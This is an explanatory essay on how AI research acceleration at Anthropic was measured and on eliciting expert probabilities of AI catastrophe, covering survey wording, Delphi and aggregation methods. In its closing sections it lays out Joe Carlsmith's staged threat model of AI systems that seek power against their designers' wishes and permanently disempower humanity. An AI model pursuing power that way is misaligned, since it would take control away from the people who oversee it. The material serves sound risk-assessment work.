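METR's own experiment gave it a further reason to distrust the survey. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR (2026), with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed the tools had made them faster, and on average they overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points.

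METR did not find the slowdown again in a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these speedup estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and one compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, so the trial missed the work where AI helped most. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part.

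The developers in the first trial overestimated how useful AI was, whereas the dangerous mistake with Opus 4.6 would be to underestimate it. If Anthropic's staff also tended to overestimate AI and still said that the model could not replace a researcher, their answer would be more reassuring. METR's objection is stronger for the question Anthropic actually asked, which was what the model might do after three months of improvements. Staff get quick feedback on how the model handles today's work, but none on scaffolding that nobody has built. METR was especially sceptical of judgments about how far better elicitation could take a model that people had not used for long.

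Others doubted the productivity figures because they seemed too high. When Anthropic surveyed heavy users of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the median answer was that it doubled their productivity, and the mean was more than threefold. On LessWrong, *wunan's shortform* quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that these numbers were inflated but also thought that Anthropic had offered very little evidence against imminent, dramatic acceleration. These views are compatible, because an overestimate of productivity isn't evidence of safety. After a later survey for Claude Mythos Preview gave a fourfold figure, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested that a third party should conduct the interviews and that Anthropic should state what its own leaders believe.

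The answers also depend on what "more productive" means. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), people reported a median 3x gain in speed from AI, but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work.

Records of what people produce don't rely on self-report, but interpreting them requires other assumptions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. That inference depends on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the inference.

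### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

By the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic had changed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the new one. The first is a model that could do the work of the company's entire research and engineering staff without costing much more, which is much harder than replacing one junior researcher. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the earlier rate. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. The second route addresses METR's earlier objection that progress could speed up dangerously while people still had their jobs.

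In August, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold, as SiliconANGLE reported. Its leading indicators pointed to acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, calculated in November that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR therefore found it plausible that the company had met the threshold by mid-July, though Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

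A larger study that METR published the same day showed how imprecise the measurement is. Over eleven weeks, a small METR team examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, looked at employee surveys and interviewed about fifteen staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

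METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025. That would easily meet the "substantial part" condition. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can check the benchmark figures and have to take much of the rest on trust.

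The result surprised some people who follow the question closely. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Unreleased models account for part of the gap. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

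Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers must work much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so doubling it through algorithms alone would require them to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

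Under the same assumptions, without that last adjustment, the February survey was far from the new threshold. The assumptions imply that algorithms supply between half and two-thirds of normal progress. If Opus 4.6 really doubled its users' output, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two), and overall progress would be only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The fourfold gain in the later Mythos survey would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7. Anthropic's staff now informally report a twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate. This agreement is only modest evidence, because people have judged such effects badly before and the model is rough. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study, and concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

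Anthropic reached a similar conclusion days later by a different route. In a 10 November filing for its stock-market listing, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing all its researchers. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. February's "no" and November's "yes" are not directly comparable either, because the first was about whether a model could do a junior researcher's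 job and the second was about whether the company's progress would double.

A good reason to act on expectation is that a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from such lagging indicators. In the filing's first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, the company added that this had already happened.

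Acting on a forecast also makes the judgment harder to check. METR could examine the data behind the August rating. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models, but it could not share them because the company had redacted them. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Without those details, outsiders will find it hard to tell later whether the forecast was right.

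## Why expert surveys give different numbers, and how to word the question

Nobody can test whether AI as a whole will cause a catastrophe, so most published probabilities come from asking people, and their answers vary widely. Experts on one panel gave a median of 2% on one version of the question, while the audience at a Harvard event averaged 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Much of the gap comes from who was asked and how the question was worded, so these figures are a poor measure of how far experts disagree.

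The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). It collected answers in October 2023, before any of today's models existed, from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Random subsets of respondents received different wordings of the extinction question. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of people who lead work on extinction-level risks, surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly.

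The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly since June 2025. It puts the same questions to superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate records on geopolitical questions) and to members of the public. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). FRI ran the ninth round from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the LEAP figures below come from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

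| Who answered, and when | Number | Event | Deadline | Condition | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: AI researchers, October 2023 | 1,321 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Same survey | 661 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome | None | None | 10% | 19.4% |
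| Same survey | 655 | Future AI advances cause that outcome | 100 years | None | 5% | 14.4% |
| Same survey | 2,704 | The long-run impact on humanity is extremely bad, for example extinction | None | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% | 9% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | None | 25% | 34.1% |
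| Forecasting Research Institute: LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | – | An AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% | – |
| Same survey | – | Same event | 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% | – |
| Same survey | – | An AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% | – |

People sometimes cite surveys about policy alongside these figures. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could share that preference. In 2023, about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Opinion may well have changed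 since, but the two questions are too different for their answers to be used to measure by how much.

### The event, the deadline and the condition

The definition of the event makes the largest difference to the estimates. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same date was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The first event doesn't require any deaths, since a cyberattack or a software error in a power grid could do $100 billion in damage. An MIT study published in June 2026 also used a fairly low threshold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the study counted more than one million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, among other harms, as a catastrophe.

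"Permanent disempowerment" is harder to define than a death toll, so two people who expect the same future could give very different answers. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it.

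The summit question also didn't mention AI. It asked for the probability of extinction or disempowerment before 2100, and one attendee's estimate came mostly from dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. LEAP gives a rough idea of how much the answer would change if the question covered every cause instead of only AI. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, so the broader question would raise the answer by about half. If progress is slow, AI's share was about 30%, and the answer would more than triple.

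The deadline made a large difference in LEAP. Assuming rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity rose from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. In the 2023 survey, adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps the researchers thought that nearly all the danger fell within that period. They may also have paid little attention to the deadline because each saw only one version of the question, whereas LEAP's experts gave forecasts for several dates.

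An estimate that depends on a condition, such as rapid progress, is not an estimate of the overall risk. To get the overall risk, a forecaster also needs the probability of the condition. Suppose two people both accept LEAP's medians for 2100, and suppose for simplicity that progress can only be slow or rapid. If r is the probability of rapid progress, then

overall risk = r × 10% + (1 − r) × 2%

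Someone who puts r at 20% gets 3.6%, and someone who puts it at 80% gets 8.4%. They agree on how dangerous each kind of progress would be and disagree only about how likely each kind is.

LEAP's forecasters may also have assumed that a world with rapid progress would differ from one with slow progress in other ways, for example by having weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries. The fivefold difference between the two scenarios is therefore not an estimate of what slowing AI down would achieve.

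### The dispute over LEAP's 23%

FRI seemed to have already published the missing probability in late 2025, when it announced that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, compress years of research into days or weeks, and outcompete any human software engineer. The slow scenario got 28%, which leaves about half for a moderate one. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, objected that these figures misreported the experts' answers.

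FRI asked its experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario was closest to what had happened. It had good reason to ask this way, because votes can be counted even when it is hard to settle whether a scenario made up of several vague achievements has come true.

But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". That expert answers 23% but believes "rapid" has no chance of getting the most votes. Another expert thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. That expert also answers 23%, which in this case is the probability that "rapid" will get the most votes. Readers can't tell from the answers alone which kind of expert gave them. The word "closest" adds another difficulty, because panellists could choose "rapid" as the best match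 even if no AI had written a prize-worthy novel.

FRI accepted the criticism and changed its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of r in the formula above.

### The same question in different words

Grace and colleagues assigned their wordings at random, so they could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who answered. The loss-of-control wording received higher answers than the general one, with a median of 10% rather than 5% and a mean of 19.4% rather than 16.2%. Its answers should have been no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. The standard error is about 1.0 points for the loss-of-control mean and 0.6 for the general one, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between the means less than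 1% of the time. The 2022 survey found a similar gap. A likely explanation is that a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category, so it feels more probable.

The question about machines that outperform people at every task assumes that such machines exist, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction, so most people ought to give it a higher probability than they give to extinction from AI in general. Yet the median was the same and the mean was lower, at 9%. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and people who have to leave room for good outcomes may well put less on the worst one. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the different questions as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but harder to defend for the means.

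Wording affected predicted dates even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Respondents who named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of the task milestone put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

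The largest effect comes from an experiment with members of the public, in which Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. When people answered in odds of "1 in X", after seeing example odds for rare events, their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than when they answered in percentages, almost the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million. On a percentage scale, 1% feels very small, and few people think of writing 0.0001%. But the odds format isn't neutral either, because a list of very rare events suggests that the answer should be very small too.

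The percentage format may affect researchers less, since they are used to working with numbers. Grace and colleagues add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher answers, which suggests that examples of rare events wouldn't lower their estimates drastically. This is weak evidence, because people who already worry about AI risk may think about it more. The experiment would have to be repeated on researchers to find out how much of their 5% depends on the format.

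### Who answers, and who declines

The summit's organisers acknowledged that their respondents had probably already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. The median of 25% therefore indicates how worried the field's leaders are, but can't be generalised to AI researchers as a whole.

Who answers has a large effect even when the question stays nearly the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes. In the 2023 survey, 38% of researchers gave such outcomes a chance of 10% or more. The Harvard audience is harder to compare because the organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the 2023 question, offered ranges instead of a free choice of number, and asked more than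 two years later. They list these differences, and the fact that people interested in the subject chose to attend, as possible reasons for the high average.

Even when a survey invites everyone in a field, only some respond. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 15% of the researchers with working email addresses responded, and about half of those who got the general extinction question gave a probability of 5% or more. If the other 85% could hold any view, the share of all invited researchers who would have given 5% or more could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, though it is very unlikely to be near either extreme. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague, offered $50 for taking part, and found no sign of a response bias that would change the results much.

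People who receive a vague invitation can still drop out once they see the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He thought many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If other sceptics also declined for this reason, the survey overstates concern, but one refusal doesn't show how many did.

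An open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which University College London researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only 3% put existential risks first. That is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry more about harms that seem almost certain. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought AI-spread misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern. Open questions are useful for learning what is on researchers' minds, but they can't replace asking for a probability.

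AI experts also differ in how much they know about the arguments for danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Learning about the arguments may raise people's estimates, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them. A survey that asks each person only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

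### Why the mean is three times the median

With the general wording in the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Ten hypothetical answers of 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75% would give the same figures. The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%. The two highest answers make up 71% of that total. If the highest were 95% instead of 75%, the mean would rise to 18.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

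The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks, but the mean is more useful to someone who has to act and has no idea which of the ten to believe. If each has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is the sum of one-tenth of each answer, which is the mean. Such a person can't ignore a researcher who says 75% merely because most of the others disagree. But the mean also gives full weight to anyone who misread the question or carelessly typed 50%, and a large online survey will include some people who did. Quoting both figures, with the share of people who answered above 10% or 25%, tells readers much more than either figure alone.

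### Rewriting "How likely is AI doom?"

Two people can agree on every fact about the year 2050 and still disagree about whether "AI doom" happened. A better question has to specify which outcomes count as doom.

A survey question about "doom" needs a measurable threshold. LEAP's threshold, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, is a good starting point because survivors could check whether it had been passed. Read literally, though, it includes ordinary deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or nearly 4% of humanity over five years, so a disaster would need to kill only a little over 6% more to pass the threshold. The question should count only deaths above the normal number. Disempowerment without mass death needs a separate question because the threshold leaves it out.

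The word "AI" causes as much trouble. Some LEAP forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others disagreed. The question therefore needs a rule for deciding when AI is the cause, and someone to apply it. One possible version is:

> What is the probability that, in some period of five years or less between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2050, an event caused by AI kills more than 10% of the people alive when the period began? The 10% includes only deaths above the number that the United Nations projected before the event. AI means any system that people built using machine learning. AI caused the event if the extra deaths would probably have stayed below 10% had no such system acted or given help. The organisers will name five assessors before anyone answers, and the assessors will decide by majority vote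 before the end of 2052 whether such an event happened. Your answer can be a percentage, with as many decimal places as you need, or odds of 1 in X.

Difficult cases are a good way to test the wording. If terrorists release an engineered virus that kills a billion people, the event counts only if they would probably have failed without AI's help. A nuclear war that starts because a machine-learning system raised a false alarm counts, even though people launched the missiles. A famine that kills 7% of humanity after an AI-driven financial crash doesn't count, even if adding ordinary deaths would bring the total above 10%. The assessors might still find some cases hard to judge, but anyone who reads their verdict will resolve the question the same way.

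A survey can ask about the pace of progress separately, using a majority vote to settle whether progress was rapid. Respondents would first give the probability that, in January 2031, most LEAP panellists will say that "rapid" best describes progress up to the end of 2030. They would then answer the question above twice, once assuming the panel votes that way and once assuming it doesn't. Someone who gives the vote a 30% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 6% if it happens and 1% if it doesn't, should put the overall risk at 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.5%. If they had earlier put the overall risk at 10%, at least one of their answers needs to change.

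## Drawing numbers from a panel of experts, step by step

*Expert elicitation* is a formal procedure for getting probabilities or quantities, with reasons, from people who know a subject. The experts can usually see one another's reasoning and answer again. A survey records only each person's first answer, and respondents never learn that a colleague read the question differently or knew of evidence that would have changed their minds. Organisers of an elicitation want the experts to share what they know without deferring to whoever is most senior or talks the most.

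### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, developed the best-known procedure, the *Delphi method*, in the 1950s. Experts answer alone and give their reasons. An organiser removes the names, compiles the answers and sends them to the whole group. Each expert may then revise their answer. Most studies repeat this two or three times. Because the experts don't know who said what, junior researchers can contradict famous ones, who can back down without embarrassment.

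Agreement reached in this way is only weak evidence of accuracy. Some experts move towards the group because a colleague made a good argument and others because they dislike being the outlier, and readers can't tell which from the final numbers.

The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi that adds a conversation. Experts study the question and make a private estimate. They then discuss their differences and make a second private estimate, and the organiser combines the second set with a formula. The discussion is for sharing evidence and clarifying what the words mean, not for reaching agreement. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to identify emerging issues in biotechnology, and kept the scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*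 (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on questions about natural resources. The pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individual experts, and the discussion improved them further, partly by removing ambiguity.

IDEA also asks for numbers in an unusual way. The older *three-point* format asks for a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and tells the expert how confident to be in the range, often 80%. Experts tend to give ranges that are much too narrow. The *four-step* question leaves the confidence level open:

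1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your limits?

The organiser can then convert everyone's range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is that 20 criminal groups will attempt a certain attack, and the expert is 50% confident that the number will be between 10 and 40. A simple way to turn this into an 80% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/50. The lower distance grows from 10 to 16 and the upper from 20 to 32, so the new range is 4 to 52.

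Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-step question in three studies of 21 to 34 experts each, mostly epidemiologists and ecologists. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in earlier research. The four-step question outperformed the three-point format by 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing.

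The question works best for quantities that someone could eventually count, such as attacks per year. The answer is harder to interpret for a one-off event. An expert who puts the probability of extinction between 1% and 10% shows how unsettled their opinion is, but no later observation could show that the range was right.

### The 2026 Delphi study of 24 AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to assess 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The core team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters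 ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts distributed 100 points among five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. In later rounds, their earlier answers were already filled in, and they saw charts of the group's answers, other people's comments and a summary of those comments.

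Under the first assumption, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic efforts, both averages fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

These numbers are high partly because the study set a low threshold for catastrophe: a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy also counted. One panellist thought it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years without any single event that most people would call a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They also note that forecasting tournaments produced probabilities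 of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for catastrophes with a far higher death toll of around 800 million.

The 18 figures also don't show how likely at least one catastrophe is. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing one, the answer would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they tended to occur together, it could be little more than 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. The study had no question about this overall probability, and its categories overlap, since an AI-designed virus would belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

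By the final round, the experts agreed most at the ends of the scales. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating of vulnerability or responsibility as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most were exactly on it. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap may come from the rule, because at least half the group must choose the top score for it to be the median, while a middle median can come from people split between high and low. The experts broadly agreed that users and the public are the most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governments bear the most responsibility.

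The experts agreed much less about severity. The typical expected harm was "substantial", two levels below catastrophic, but they differed sharply over how likely catastrophic harm was. They differed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, which have no historical record to base an estimate on, than about risks such as cybercrime. These differences remained after three rounds of comments. More evidence might resolve them, but it would help less with the disagreements about responsibility, which are partly about who ought to act.

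The written comments showed that one question, about the welfare of AI systems, was faulty. Some experts had considered harm to the AI, and others harm to people. The team left those ratings out of its main charts. An ordinary survey would have reported them as a low level of concern.

The panel members volunteered, so their views may differ from those of people who didn't take part. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey. Letting people rate only their own specialities draws on their knowledge, but they may have chosen a speciality because it worries them.

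### Three ways to combine five answers

The 21.5% is a mean, and the experts disagreed most about this part of the scale, so combining their answers another way could have given a noticeably different figure. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* explains that a group can either agree on one number or use a formula to produce it. Using a formula avoids the social pressure of reaching agreement, but someone still has to choose the formula.

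Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%. Calculating the *geometric mean of odds* starts with converting each probability to odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For example, 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. The five odds are 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives 0.0358, which converts back to a probability of 0.0358/1.0358, or about 3.5%.

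| Rule | The five answers | If the lowest is 0.001%, not 0.1% | If the highest is 90%, not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |

As in the surveys, the median is the safest choice when some answers may be careless, but it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from it. It would still be 5% if the two most worried experts had said 6% and 7%.

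The mean suits someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, for the reason given in the discussion of surveys. It also keeps related answers consistent. If every expert's probabilities for a set of outcomes add up to 100%, the means will too, which the other rules don't guarantee. But the mean is almost the same whether the most optimistic expert says one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

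The geometric mean of odds does register it, because it works with ratios. The step from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as the step from 10% to 50%. This is attractive for rare events, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% is a real disagreement about the world. If all five experts then learn something that triples their odds, the combined odds also triple, to about 0.108, or 9.7%, whether the organiser combines the answers before or after the experts update. The order does affect the arithmetic mean, since tripling the odds of the original mean gives 31%, while averaging the experts' updated answers gives 23%.

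The geometric mean is too sensitive to tiny numbers. If one expert writes 0%, the combined answer is zero, whatever the others write. People are also poor at telling 0.1% from 0.001%, as the survey experiments with odds and percentages showed.

None of the three rules is correct in every case. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth adding if the probability was above 2%, and all three rules favour adding them with the original five answers. If the lowest answer drops to 0.001%, the geometric mean falls below 2% and the decision under that rule changes. An organiser should therefore choose the rule before seeing the answers, and publish the individual answers so that readers can try another. The organiser can also give more weight to experts with better records, but this requires their answers to questions that have already been resolved.

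### Splitting one big question into steps

Whatever the rule, it can only combine the answers people give, and few people have a reliable feeling for the probability of something as large as an AI takeover. *Decomposition* replaces the big question with smaller ones. The best-known example in this field is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked whether AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and split the question into six steps:

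| Step | Probability if all earlier steps happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation become possible and affordable to build by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
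| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is *conditional*, meaning that it assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The 40% for the fifth step is therefore Carlsmith's estimate for a world in which AI systems are already doing trillions of dollars of damage, not for the world of 2021. Multiplying conditional probabilities like these is ordinary probability theory:

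P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to several steps can produce an increase of that size. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities gives 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95, or 12%, so the total is much less certain than any of the numbers that go into it.

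### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that estimates of this kind tend to come out too low, and called the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Listing enough stages can make any event look unlikely. Ten stages at 80% each give 11%. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. His win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages were clearly related, since a candidate who survives the first three has shown that the usual rules don't apply to him.

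People can go wrong in several ways here. They may hesitate to write 98% even for a step that is nearly certain, and those small hesitations multiply. They may leave out other routes to the same outcome. The most damaging error is probably the failure to condition, which a made-up example shows well. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is either hard or easy, with an even chance of each. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, and someone who multiplies these gets 12.5%. The right answer is

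0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

If the first step happens, that is strong evidence that control is hard, so the probability should be 82% for the second step and 89% for the third. An estimator who ignores this evidence will be wrong by a factor of three, even though each of their numbers was reasonable on its own.

Defenders of decomposition can reply that these are mistakes in the inputs, and that Carlsmith's steps are explicitly conditional. Some events do require many things to go wrong, and a critic who rejects every low product would reject many correct ones. The same bias can also overstate risk, because splitting an outcome into required steps tends to make that outcome look unlikely. If someone argues that humanity will be safe only if five things go right, and gives each an 80% chance, they get a 33% chance of safety and a 67% chance of disaster.

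One practical check is to do the exercise in both directions and also ask for the overall probability directly. If someone gets 5% from the steps but gives 20% when asked directly, one of the two estimates needs to change, and reviewing the steps can help find the source of the gap. Routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out need their own estimates. Carlsmith's 5%, for example, covers only power-seeking AI, so someone worried about engineered pandemics would have to add that risk separately.

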